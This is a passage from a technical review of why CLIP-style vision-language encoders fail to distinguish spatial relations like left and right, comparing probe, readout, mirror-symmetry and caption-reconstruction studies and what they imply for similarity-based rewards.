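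The method is worse than CLIP at recognizing objects. On a standard test with 102 kinds of flower, its accuracy was 52.9% with synthetic training and 43.7% with COCO training, compared with CLIP's 67.7%. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou point out that it needs the full grids of patch and word vectors whenever it scores a pair, which is a burden when searching millions of stored images. This would be less of a problem for a reward, which scores only one new image per step. But the spatial training scenes covered only above, below, left and right, and Kang and colleagues report no separate results for closeness.

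## The view that the encoder holds the relation and the score cannot read it

Kang and colleagues doubled CLIP's accuracy on What's Up without changing CLIP, by training a new scorer on its patch and word vectors. Their result suggests a third explanation of the failure, that the encoder's features contain the arrangement of the objects but the native score doesn't reflect it. A readout is a rule that turns an encoder's features into a score or a decision. The native score is one readout, and another readout of the same features might work.

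A similarity reward compares only the pooled image and text embeddings, so it matters which features contain the arrangement of the objects. If the arrangement is in the patch features but not in the image embedding, no goal sentence can make the reward reflect it. If it is in the image embedding, a better sentence or a small correction to the text side might be enough.

### Colors that CLIP encodes but fails to match

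Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, made this argument for colors. CLIP does little better than chance at choosing between a caption such as "orange square and blue triangle" and the same caption with the colors swapped, with 56% accuracy on rendered shapes and 50% on rendered animals. Either the embeddings don't contain the pairing of colors with objects, or they do and comparing them doesn't detect it.

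Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a frozen network's vectors. For each kind of object, one probe predicted its color from the image embedding and another from the caption embedding. With eight colors, guessing would be right about 12% of the time. The image probes reached 96% on the shapes and 95% on the animals, and the caption probes reached 100% on both. They conclude that CLIP behaves like a bag of words only when one compares an image with a text.

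The control experiment makes CLIP's 96% a little less impressive. It used networks of the same design, trained from scratch to list the colors in a scene without saying which object had which. Guessing between the two colors in a scene would be right about 56% of the time, but probes on these networks reached 66% for images and 85% for text. So a probe can recover pairings that a network was never trained to report, and CLIP's 96% is better compared with 66% than with 12%.

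A harder test was to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. A list of the colors and shapes present would be the same with or without the red sphere. Probes on CLIP's image embeddings still detected it more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in view, while the native score stayed at chance.

If both embeddings contain the pairing, a simple correction should let the score use it. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the caption embedding t by a learned matrix A before comparing it with the image embedding x:

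$$x\cdot(A\,t)$$

They trained only A, on captions that included hard negatives. Accuracy on new scenes rose from 58% to 95% for the shapes and from 50% to 94% for the animals. Before the correction, the two encoders represented the same fact in nearly unrelated directions: the cosines between the directions that the image probes and the caption probes relied on were 0.09 to 0.20. Afterward they were 0.65 to 0.78. The corrected score still compares one vector per image with one vector per caption, which counts against the claim that no such comparison can represent pairings.

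But the correction's accuracy was only 1.29% on a dataset where some combinations, such as a brown cube, never appeared in training. A version trained on ordinary photographs also recognized single objects less well, with accuracy on the standard ImageNet test falling from 56% to 46%.

The matrix did less well on placement, which matters more for rewards than color does. The versions trained on ordinary captions with swapped nouns and adjectives scored 31% on What's Up, the same as the original CLIP. Training the matrix on half of What's Up instead brought accuracy on the other half to 54%, well above the 25% expected from guessing but well below the results for color. A linear correction can therefore extract some spatial information from the embeddings, at least for photographs much like those it was trained on.

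### Scores that have to tie

Li and colleagues approached the question from the other side and asked which scoring rules could never tell left from right, however good the encoder. Their theorems are easiest to see on a small grid. Suppose an image has eight patches, and the words "dog" and "sofa" match them with these made-up weights (dog first, then sofa):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
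|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 |
| Bottom row | 0.6 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.4 |

The dog is mostly on the left and the sofa mostly on the right. A good score should be higher for "a dog left of a sofa" than for "a sofa left of a dog".

The first theorem covers scores that ignore word order. If the encoder embeds each word separately, and the score depends only on which words occur and how often, then both captions supply the same input. Writing C⁺ for the true caption and C⁻ for the swapped one,

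$$F(I,C^+)=F(I,C^-)$$

for every image I. For example, adding up each word's best match gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for either caption. Better training can change the numbers, but the tie remains.

Taking positions into account does not help if the score compares them symmetrically, which is the second theorem. Write $d_i$ for the weight of "dog" on patch i and $s_k$ for the weight of "sofa" on patch k, and let $A_{ik}$ compare the positions of the two patches. A natural score is

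$$\sum_{i,k} d_i\,s_k\,A_{ik}$$

Swapping the objects in the caption exchanges d and s. If A is symmetric ($A_{ik}=A_{ki}$), as it is when A measures distance, the sum stays the same. In the grid, the average horizontal distance between a dog patch and a sofa patch is 2.02 columns for both captions.

Li and colleagues write this score in matrix form, with π for the weights of all the words and B for the relation between words that the caption states. They split A and B into symmetric parts (marked s) and antisymmetric parts (marked a), which change sign when one exchanges the two patches or the two words:

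$$\operatorname{tr}(\pi^\top A\,\pi B)=\operatorname{tr}(\pi^\top A^{s}\pi B^{s})+\operatorname{tr}(\pi^\top A^{a}\pi B^{a})$$

Reversing the caption's relation changes only the second term. If A is symmetric, that term is zero, so the score does not change. Swapping two nouns also changes the table of word-patch similarities, which a third theorem addresses. The swap only exchanges two columns of the table, so each word keeps its weights and the two captions still get the same score.

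For proximity relations, such a tie is correct, so the theorems do not explain the dip that Mahmoudieh and colleagues plotted in 2022.

The proved ties do not cover CLIP's native score either. CLIP's text encoder processes the whole caption in order, so swapping the objects can change the caption's embedding. Li and colleagues checked this on the 3,918 left/right items from ARO. Every swap changed the embedding, by a median distance of 0.225 in CLIP, and no two captions tied. The native score still did no better than guessing. They call both the proved ties and this failure "readout blindness", but this failure is an empirical finding.

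The gap between the two captions' native scores is

$$x\cdot\big(t(C^+)-t(C^-)\big)$$

so it depends on whether the image embedding x lines up with the difference between the captions. The size of that difference doesn't seem to be the problem. Among items that another readout of the same encoder got right, the median distance between the captions was 0.228 where the native score was also right and 0.226 where it was wrong. These measurements leave open whether pooling removes the direction or whether the image embedding contains it in a form that the captions miss.

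### Reading direction from the patches

The remedy that follows from the theorems is to make the comparison of positions antisymmetric. If $A_{ik}$ is the signed difference between the two patches' horizontal positions, exchanging dog and sofa reverses the sign of the score. Li and colleagues built a displacement readout on this idea, which needs no training:

1. A parsing rule extracts the two objects and the direction from the caption. For "a dog left of a sofa", positive means that the dog is further left.
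2. The text encoder embeds each content word on its own, and the method computes the cosine between every word and every patch.
3. The method turns these similarities into weights. Every patch has the same amount of weight to divide among the words, every word receives the same total, and better matches get more. It then subtracts what each word would get from an even split and sets negative results to zero.
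4. The average position of the patches, weighted in this way, gives each object's center.
5. The score is the signed difference between the two centers along the caption's direction.

If the numbers in the grid are the weights after step 3, the dog's center is at column 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.5, and the sofa's is at column 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.4. The dog is 1.9 columns to the left of the sofa, so the true caption scores +1.9 and the swapped one −1.9. The stray match for "dog" in column 4 moves the dog's center to the right, but not far enough to change which caption scores higher.

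With CLIP frozen, this readout raised accuracy on ARO's left/right items from 49.64% to 90.45%. (With unrelated images it fell to 49.03%, so the gain comes from the pictures.) The other test sets gave these results:

| Test set | Guessing | CLIP, native score | CLIP, displacement | SigLIP 2, displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, left/right | 50% | 49.64% | 90.45% | 92.09% |
| COCO-spatial | 50% | 45.30% | 92.33% | 96.53% |
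| What's Up, two objects on a tabletop | 50% | 53.67% | 93.22% | 100% |
| Visual Spatial Reasoning, left/right | 50% | 53.87% | 73.86% | 76.10% |
| What's Up, object and furniture | 25% | 26.96% | 31.62% | 74.26% |

The size of the displacement also helps indicate whether an answer is correct. Across the four two-way sets, the 30% of CLIP's answers with the largest displacements were 99.8% correct. The method took about 21 milliseconds per item with CLIP, compared with 9 for the native score.

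The method is clearly weakest in the bottom row, the four-way photographs that What's Up calls set A. The centers it found with CLIP contradicted the true relation in 147 of 412 photographs, compared with 36 for SigLIP 2. Part of the cause may be step 3, where a small object and a large piece of furniture compete for the same patches. Matching each word to patches independently raised CLIP's accuracy to 41.18%. Accuracy reached 60.78% with a setting that concentrated the weights on the best matches, and fell to 32.11% with one that spread them out. So CLIP's patch features hold more information about these scenes than the standard version extracts, but the result depends heavily on how words are matched to patches.

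Some errors on Visual Spatial Reasoning come instead from the caption's perspective. The readout matched 93% of the true captions written from the viewer's perspective, but only 22% of those written from an object's perspective.

These results show that patch features can be used to locate each object, which is enough to calculate a relation, but they don't show that the encoder represents "left of". The encoder only has to make the patches that show a dog resemble the word "dog". The positions come from the grid, not from the feature vectors, and subtracting one object's position from the other's gives the relation. Depth is a clear example, because Li and colleagues chose the rule for "in front of" themselves. After looking at part of ARO, they decided to count the object lower in the picture as the nearer one.

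CLIP's last layer mixes information between patches, which makes even finding the objects harder. The displacement readout bypasses this mixing. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou built a similar readout and got 77% of What's Up's left/right comparisons right with features extracted in much the same way. With CLIP's ordinary final patch vectors, accuracy was 13%, so most answers reversed left and right.

### Splitting an embedding with a mirror

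The native score never sees the patch map. To test whether left and right survive in the pooled embedding, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used the fact that a mirror exchanges left and right but keeps the objects. Write z(I) for the embedding of a photograph and z(FI) for that of its flipped copy, and define

$$z^{+}=\tfrac12\big(z(I)+z(FI)\big),\qquad z^{-}=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big)$$

A photograph's embedding is the sum of a part that stays the same when the photograph is mirrored and a part that changes sign. If a photograph had the embedding (0.96, 0.28) and its mirror image had (0.96, −0.28), the unchanged part would be (0.96, 0) and the part that changes sign would be (0, 0.28). In real encoders the part that changes sign is much smaller, with a length of around 0.05 in an embedding of length 1.

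Any score that multiplies the embedding by a fixed vector w satisfies

$$w\cdot z(I)-w\cdot z(FI)=2\,w\cdot z^{-}(I)$$

When a linear score compares a photograph with its mirror image, the unchanged part cancels, so only the reversed part can help tell them apart. This holds for both a linear probe and the native score, where the weight vector w is the caption's embedding.

A nonzero reversed part is weak evidence that the encoder holds the relation, because a lamp in the background or a shadow on the wall can also produce one. So the researchers trained probes to predict whether the object was left or right of the furniture in 206 photographs from What's Up's set A, and tested them on pairs of objects the probes had not seen. Across ten encoders, the probes were right 77% to 99% of the time from the reversed part and 65% to 94% of the time from the whole embedding. The range for the whole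 embedding is the relevant one for a similarity reward, because computing the reversed part also requires embedding a mirrored copy of each image.

For the native score, the researchers compared each photograph with its mirror image under the same caption. They again used the opposite caption to correct for encoders that prefer one of the two images regardless of the caption. Five of the ten encoders show the pattern:

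| Encoder | Probe on whole embedding | Probe on reversed part | Native score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (transformer) | 67.4% | 77.1% | 51.0% |
| CLIP (convolutional) | 81.6% | 91.3% | 47.1% |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 69.8% | 86.3% | 49.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest tested | 65.0% | 93.7% | 50.0% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 93.7% | 99.0% | 50.0% |

ConvNeXt-CLIP is a convolutional encoder trained on LAION-2B. The probes and the native score use the same embeddings, so in this case the embeddings contain the information that determines which caption is correct, but the score doesn't reflect it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call this an access failure.

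However, the probes may be detecting only the small object's position. In these photographs the furniture stands in the center and only the small object moves. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou checked this with an object detector and found that the small object's side of the frame gives the right label for 101 of 102 pairs. (The remaining pair's labels are swapped.) A probe could therefore succeed even if the embedding recorded only "small thing on the left" and didn't link each object to its place. The researchers acknowledge this and don't treat the result as evidence that the embedding tracks both objects.

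### Why a direction at right angles reads nothing

An image embedding can encode whether an object is on the left or the right even when no caption's similarity score reveals it. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and the second is 0.05 when a mug is on the left and −0.05 when it is on the right. The first varies from photo to photo for unrelated reasons, such as lighting, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe that uses only the second coordinate always identifies the side correctly.

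The native score chooses a caption by multiplying the image embedding by the difference between the two caption embeddings, "left" minus "right". Suppose this difference is (0.2, 0), at right angles to the images' left-right direction. A photo whose first coordinate is 0.1 then gets a lead of 0.02 for "left", whichever side the mug is on. The choice depends entirely on the lighting, and it is right half the time. Turning the caption difference toward the second coordinate improves matters slowly at first:

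| Angle between caption difference and image difference | 90° | 85° | 60° | 30° | 0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the native score | 50% | 52% | 61% | 81% | 100% |

The table assumes that the first coordinate follows a normal distribution. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use the general form of the same calculation:

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot\Delta\mu}{2\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta}}\right)$$

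Here δ is the caption difference, Δμ is the difference between the average embeddings of "left" and "right" photographs, Σ describes how much photographs of the same kind vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator measures how well δ aligns with Δμ, and the denominator measures how much irrelevant variation the captions pick up.

In all ten encoders, the caption difference was nearly perpendicular to the direction that best separated left from right in the images, with cosines of at most 0.079 in size. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, so the caption difference was hardly more aligned with the image direction than a random direction would be. The formula predicted the native left/right accuracies to within 1.6 percentage points on average. This is a weak test because those accuracies were all close to 50%, but for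 "on" and "under", where accuracies ranged from 50.5% to 72.8%, the predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.95. When the best possible direction replaces the caption difference, the formula predicts 93.5% accuracy for left and right.

### A search through a million captions

The failure does not seem to come from the choice of words. The best of 22 ordinary phrasings of the relation, chosen on some object pairs and tested on others, reached 48% to 56% accuracy, depending on the encoder. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou embedded 20,000 COCO captions and kept the 128 directions along which the embeddings varied most. The best mixture of these directions separated left from right with 69% to 97% accuracy, so the space that captions occupy does contain useful directions. But such a mixture need not be the embedding of any actual sentence.

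The researchers generated a million captions from templates, varying the wording, word order and object names. For each encoder, they chose the best pair of captions on half of the object pairs and tested it on the other half. They had decided beforehand to count 65% as success. In nine of the ten encoders, the median result was between 49.0% and 55.8%, and no single test passed 65%. A language model's paraphrases and a program that searched word by word, which they tried on three encoders, did no better than the templates.

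The exception was ConvNeXt-CLIP, where the search found captions with a median accuracy of 67.8% over 20 splits of the object pairs. The winning caption begins "somewhat a picture of the the blanket", which nobody would write as a goal. A probe also distinguishes left from right most accurately on ConvNeXt-CLIP's embedding, so a caption difference needs less alignment with the image difference to succeed. The winning caption difference had a cosine of 0.128 with the image difference, compared with 0.023 for an ordinary phrasing. From that cosine, the formula predicted an accuracy of 61.5%, and the measured accuracy was 63.5%.

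A finite search that finds no working caption shows that rephrasing is a poor way to fix a left/right reward, since someone writing a goal sentence will try a few dozen versions at most. An untested caption could still work.

If the left-right directions for captions and images merely fail to line up, rotating the caption direction onto the image direction might fix the problem. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried this with thirteen encoders, and none reached their 70% target. But the test was not fair, because they had estimated the image direction from composites of cut-out objects, whose embeddings turned out to hold hardly any left/right information. The matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues trained on What's Up itself is better evidence that a correction can recover some spatial information.

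This account is compatible with the view that training never required the encoders to represent relations. Koishigarina and colleagues blame training for the mismatch they found, because the contrastive loss does little to make the two encoders record a pairing in the same direction. The measurements show that the failure occurs when the embeddings are compared. The two views differ on what to repair, since the image encoder can be left unchanged if its embedding already contains left and right.

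### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A standard objection to such evidence is that a probe can find information that the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Probes on BERT's vectors detected where phrases begin with 85% accuracy and where they end with 83%, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then removed everything a linear probe could use to detect these boundaries. BERT's accuracy at predicting words didn't fall, going from 94.0% to 94.2% after they removed the information about beginnings and to 94.3% after they removed the information about ends.

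Removing information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, how well a probe could detect a property was almost unrelated to how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

For CLIP's native score, the objection largely restates the claim, since Mostajabdaveh and Zhou argue that the score does not use the left/right information in the embedding. They also test this directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, describes activation patching, which replaces part of a network's vector with the same part from another input and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Replacing the reversed part of a photograph's embedding with that of its mirror image gives exactly the mirror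 image's embedding, because $z^{+}-z^{-}=z(FI)$, so comparing the two images under one caption is already a patching test. After the correction for the wrong caption, the result was 47% to 51%, so the swap did not push the score toward the caption that fits.

The objection is stronger against the claim that CLIP "understands" left and right but fails to express it. An embedding can retain some information about an object's position as a by-product of processing the picture, just as the networks that Koishigarina and colleagues trained only to list colors retained information about color pairings. The encoder may not use that information to relate two objects.

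A reward designer can set that question aside, because a new readout can use the information even if the native score never did. The reward then depends on how reliably that readout works on the images the agent will produce. The probes had favorable conditions, since each image showed only one small object beside a centered piece of furniture. On the cluttered photographs of Visual Spatial Reasoning, probes on the whole embedding were right only 47.5% to 52.7% of the time.

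## At which step the relation is lost

All three explanations predict a native score near chance, but they differ on where the arrangement is lost. The patch features may not encode it because training never required it. They may encode it, but pooling may then discard it because one vector cannot hold it. Or the image and caption embeddings may both retain it after pooling, but in different directions, so it doesn't affect the score.

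The patch features contain enough information to tell left from right. Two readouts that need no training locate the objects in these features and compute their order from their positions. The relation must therefore be lost in pooling the image, pooling the caption or comparing the two.

### Pasted pairs that trade places

Probes on the What's Up photographs found left and right in the image embedding, but only the small object moves in those photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou therefore made images in which both objects move. They cut two objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them onto a plain background, and rotated their positions in 90-degree steps while keeping the objects upright, so that object A was to the right of object B, then below it, to the left of it and above it. They made 300 sets of four images.

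In the "left" and "right" images of a set, the same two objects occupy the same two places. They differ only in which object is where. The researchers trained probes on the image embeddings of some sets and tested them on others:

| | Guessing | CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (convolutional) | SigLIP 2, largest tested | ConvNeXt-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical? | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
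| A on the left or right? Linear probe | 50% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 46.3% | 54.0% |
| A on the left or right? Best nonlinear probe | 50% | 51.3% | 61.3% | 47.7% | 55.7% |
| All four arrangements, linear probe | 25% | 47.5% | 50.8% | 48.4% | 49.4% |
| All four arrangements, native score | 25% | 25.2% | 27.5% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| All four arrangements, from patch features | 25% | 81.9% | 81.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% |

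Across all ten encoders, probes distinguished horizontal from vertical with at least 99.8% accuracy. On the side (left or right, above or below), nine of the ten stayed near chance. Only the convolutional CLIP passed the researchers' 60% threshold, and only on some versions of the test. In the four-way test, these probes scored about 50%, as would a probe that always got the axis right and guessed the side. A fixed formula with no trained parts scored 81% to 99% using the patch features of the same images. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou conclude that pooling keeps the axis and discards the side.

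Two tests ruled out obvious objections. The first checked whether the nonlinear probes had too little data. It added an artificial label to the same embeddings, as strong as the real difference between the images but impossible for a linear probe to detect. All three kinds of nonlinear probe recovered the label at least 97.8% of the time. The second test checked whether the plain background was a problem by rebuilding 207 sets on blurred photographs. The probes still identified the axis in 88% to 99% of cases and the side in 43% to 59%.

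Pooling could preserve which places are occupied but lose which object is in each. This would happen if the embedding were a plain sum of one vector for each object and one for each occupied place. Then "dog + bus + left + right" would be the same sum whichever of the two was on the left, while "dog + bus + top + bottom" would be a different one. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou leave the cause open, and a plain sum can't fully explain the result, because swapping the objects does change the embedding. From the lengths they report, the embeddings of two images whose objects have traded places are typically 0.20 to 0.35 apart, depending on the encoder. The probes did not detect a change that has the same meaning for every pair of objects.

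### A label that the image does not contain

That failure may have a simpler cause, which would affect even a perfect encoder. The probe has to decide whether A is on the left, but it receives only the image embedding, without the objects' names, and the objects differ from set to set. In a set where A is a dog and B is a bus, an image with the dog on the left gets the label "A on the left". If the researchers had called the bus A, the same image would get the opposite label.

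A probe can predict the label for a new set only if the A objects share a property that the B objects lack, such as being larger. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou describe no such property. If they assigned the roles at random, a person looking at the pictures would also be right half the time.

The same thing happens in the made-up placement from the discussion of the impossibility proof. Each object has its own direction $r$ for its side, so the embedding changes by a multiple of $r_A-r_B$ when A and B swap sides. The embedding separates the two arrangements of every pair. But the difference changes sign when the objects' roles are reversed, so a linear probe that is right when the dog is A and the bus is B must be wrong when the bus is A and the dog is B. It scores 50% when roles are assigned at random.

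The artificial label doesn't test for this problem, because the researchers built it into the vectors. The comparison with the patch features isn't fair either, because the formula applied to them takes both object names as input. The result for the axis is still valid, because telling whether two objects are side by side doesn't require knowing which is A.

The same doubt applies to the cluttered photographs of *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, where Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's probes on the image embedding also stayed near chance. On a subset with 56 common pairs of object types, the probes scored 48.1% to 54.2% and the patch formula scored 72.3% to 75.4%. But the patch formula receives information about which object the caption puts first, which the probe lacks and the photograph does not show. With a cat on the left and a laptop on the right, the answer is "left" if the caption is about the cat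 and "right" if it is about the laptop.

What's Up happens to avoid the problem because its captions always name the small object first, so the picture alone shows whether "the small thing is on the left". This may be why results differ between the clean photographs and the pasted pairs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou offer another explanation, that the photographs require only the position of one moving object, while the pasted pairs require the embedding to tie each object to its place. Both explanations fit the results for ConvNeXt-CLIP, whose probes reached 99.0% on the photographs and 54.0% on the pasted pairs.

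A better test would use the same two objects throughout, say a red block and a yellow one, swap their positions across many images, and train a probe for "red on the left". Koishigarina and colleagues set up their color probes this way, with a separate probe for each kind of object. Until someone does the same for placement, the pasted pairs show only that the embedding holds no general "A is on the left" signal that works for unnamed objects, and it may still encode which object is where.

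The half-image test by Li and colleagues, in which the encoder embeds each half of a picture separately, is still some indirect evidence that pooling is at fault. On the What's Up photographs of two objects on a tabletop, CLIP got 100% of the left/right and front/behind pairs right with half-images, against 53.67% with whole pictures. So an object's identity survives pooling and comparison. The errors appear when one vector has to represent two objects and their places, although this test can't show whether that vector lacks the link between each object and its place or contains the link but isn't matched to the right caption.

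### Recomputing the positions from the patches

The fixed formula in the last row of the table is what Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call a spatial moment. Write $p_j$ for the vector of patch j, in the space that images and captions share, and $x_j$ for its horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. For an image with N patches, the horizontal moment is

$$X=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\,p_j$$

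scaled to length one. A vertical moment Y uses the height of each patch instead. With t(A) for the embedding of "a photo of a" followed by the object's name, the score for "A left of B" is

$$X\cdot\big(t(B)-t(A)\big)$$

Because dot products distribute over sums, X·t(A) equals the average of the patches' similarities to A, each multiplied by the patch's position. Here is a row of four patches with made-up similarities:

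| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Plain average | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | | |
| Similarity to "dog" | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Similarity to "sofa" | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The moment for "dog" is (−0.30 − 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.10)/4 = −0.05. "A dog left of a sofa" therefore scores 0.06 − (−0.05) = 0.11, and "a dog right of a sofa" scores −0.11. Scaling X to length one would multiply both scores by the same positive number. Reversing the row leaves the plain averages at 0.16 and 0.18 but changes the sign of the moments, and therefore of the scores.

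The word "left" only decides the order of the subtraction and never passes through the text encoder, so the captions' left-right direction no longer has to match the images'. The method also needs only two extra vectors per image, which a search engine can compute in advance.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou added the moments to the native score and repeated their search test on 118,287 photographs, in which the right photograph competes with others that show the same two kinds of object the other way round:

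| Range over ten encoders | Guessing | Native score | With moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right, against one wrong photograph | 50% | 51.0–52.7% | 80.8–96.2% |
| Above/below, against one wrong photograph | 50% | 49.7–52.7% | 78.1–93.1% |
| Left/right, first among 21 | 4.8% | 4.5–5.9% | 36.5–75.3% |
| Above/below, first among 21 | 4.8% | 3.6–7.3% | 28.9–61.0% |

The labels came from the centers of boxes around the objects, which suits a method that uses average positions. On other photographs, an ordinary object detector that compares box centers did about as well as the moments. Both scored 99.0% on What's Up, and on *Visual Spatial Reasoning* the detector scored 77.5% and the moments 76.3%. The patch features are in effect an object detector that needs little compute.

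The method needs a query already split into object, relation and object. When a simple program split queries that a language model had paraphrased, it succeeded for 37% of the left/right queries, and average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%. This matters for a search engine but hardly for a reward, because someone who writes a single goal sentence can split it by hand.

Each name must also refer to only one object. With three chairs in the room, the moment for "chair" mixes the positions of all three. On a harder set of photographs that included such cases, average left/right accuracy was 83%. A tabletop with several blocks of the same color would cause the same problem.

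The score also doesn't fit "next to", because it generally grows as A moves further to the left of B. An agent rewarded for "left of" would therefore push the two apart. The distance between the objects is fixed within each set of pasted pairs, so the pairs can't show at which step information about closeness is lost.

### From words to a caption vector

A similarity reward also depends on the caption embedding, and there the loss is easier to locate. For the test of changed captions in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani generated captions of up to five short sentences from the labels of Visual Genome photographs. They then changed one color or one relation, for example "on" to "beneath". After a color change, CLIP's vectors for the old and new captions had an average cosine of 0.943. After a change of relation it was 0.992, so the caption vector hardly moved. (They measured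 the vector at the end-of-text marker, just before the final normalization and projection.)

A small movement could still be a clear signal if it always went the same way. To check, Garg and Shani trained probes to name the color or relation in the original captions, then tested whether the probes named the new one after the change. They report accuracy minus the guessing rate, which the table adds back:

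| What the probe receives | New color | New relation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 8% | 6% |
| Vector at the changed word | 100% | 99% |
| Average of all word vectors | 39% | 16% |
| Vector at the end-of-text marker | 40% | 13% |
| Plain count of the caption's words | 42% | 43% |

The 99% result is unsurprising, since the vector at the word "beneath" starts out as a code for that word. Garg and Shani treat it only as a sign that the encoder can still identify the word at that point. But it does show where the relation is lost, because in the last layer the relation is still available at the word that expresses it and mostly gone from the vector that represents the whole caption.

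Compressing five sentences into one vector accounts for part of this. When the caption was only the changed sentence, the probe identified the new relation 55% of the time from the end-of-text vector and 76% from the average of the word vectors, compared with 100% from a word count. Goal sentences for rewards are short, so 55% is the more relevant figure, and it is still far below 100% for a caption that contains little besides the relation and two objects.

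Garg and Shani also tested whether the caption vector records which object is where. They wrote 1,280 single sentences, swapped the objects in each, and trained a probe to tell the original from the swapped version, which it did correctly 57.4% of the time. They take this as a weak trace of word order, and as an upper limit, because the probe could be using plausibility instead. "A cup on a table", for example, is more plausible than "a table on a cup".

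But the vector may contain more information about word order than the 57.4% suggests. Nothing in the words "a dog left of a cat" and "a cat left of a dog" shows which one describes the photograph. The probe would have to guess on such pairs even if the encoder preserved word order perfectly, for much the same reason as with the pasted objects.

Asking for the caption itself avoids this problem. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model to reconstruct captions from single caption vectors. They then tested it on new and often odd captions, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", and counted only word-for-word matches:

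| Text encoder | Captions like "a cat and a dog" | Captions like "a cat to the left of a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller version | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| CLIP, larger version | 48.4% | 17.8% |
| NegCLIP | 52.8% | 36.2% |
| Sentence-BERT, trained on text only | 56.0% | 44.8% |

Exact matching is a strict test, and the smaller CLIP often fails it even without a relation. In the larger CLIP, adding a relation makes the caption much harder to recover, and the success rate drops from 48.4% to 17.8%. As a check, the researchers trained a text encoder specifically to make its captions recoverable. From its single vector of 1,024 numbers, the language model reconstructed 92.9% of the captions, averaged over many caption types. So one vector can hold a short sentence that includes a relation.

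NegCLIP's vector has 512 numbers, the same as the smaller CLIP's, but the share of "left of" captions that can be recovered from it is almost six times as high. NegCLIP's native score on left and right still stayed at chance in Li and colleagues' balanced test. Kamath and colleagues likewise found that a caption must be recoverable to match well with images, but that being recoverable is not enough.

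### Why the comparison can fail on its own

Even if the image embedding held the arrangement perfectly, accuracy could still be stuck at 50%, depending on how the caption embedding changes when "left" becomes "right". Let δ be the embedding of "a dog left of a sofa" minus that of "a dog right of a sofa", and let x be the embedding of an image with the dog on the left. The true caption gets the higher score if x·δ is positive.

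When the caption names the sofa first, "a sofa left of a dog" is false for the same image and "a sofa right of a dog" is true. To score these correctly, the vector for the "left" caption minus the vector for the "right" caption must have a negative product with x. If changing "left" to "right" always adds the same vector, whatever the objects, this difference equals δ, just as it does when the dog comes first. The product of δ and x cannot be both positive and negative, so the score gets one of the two choices right and the other wrong, however good the image encoder is.

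Mostajabdaveh and Zhou describe the caption difference as nearly constant whatever objects the caption names. They averaged it over each half of their object pairs, and the two averages agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of at least 0.988. Their description may be slightly too strong, because averages over 150 pairs can agree well even when the individual pairs vary a good deal. Only the part of the difference that varies with the names can help decide which object is on the left, and the averages don't show how large that part is.

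They also checked whether the text encoder builds a useful direction in an earlier layer and loses it later. They applied each encoder's own final steps to every layer's output to get caption embeddings, then used these to score What's Up's left/right photographs. In the eight encoders where this method proved reliable, accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 53.4% at all 147 layers, so stopping the text encoder early would not fix the reward.

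A mismatch between image and text vectors inside the encoders does not matter if later layers remove it. In the toy encoders that learned left and right from rows of pixels, Yamamoto and colleagues found that the image and text vectors for the same object had little in common at first. They suspect that successive layers rotate the two into alignment before the final comparison. In CLIP and SigLIP 2, the image and text vectors for objects end up aligned, but those for left and right do not.

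### What this does to the three explanations

The image encoder evidently retains some spatial information that its training did not require. Captions hardly ever say whether two objects are side by side or one above the other, yet that information survives pooling almost perfectly. This contradicts the simplest form of the idea that training never required relations, in which the encoder never registers where things are. The idea fits the text encoder much better, since CLIP's caption vector keeps colors but drops most relations, and fine-tuning with swapped words makes it keep more.

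The pasted pairs would be the best evidence so far for the single-vector explanation if the probes had received the objects' names. Since they didn't, an embedding that preserved the arrangement could have given the same result. The reconstructed captions are evidence against the explanation, at least for text, because they show that a vector of ordinary size can hold two objects and the relation between them. They don't directly answer Kang and colleagues' impossibility proof, since it concerns a space that images and captions share, but that proof also has gaps.

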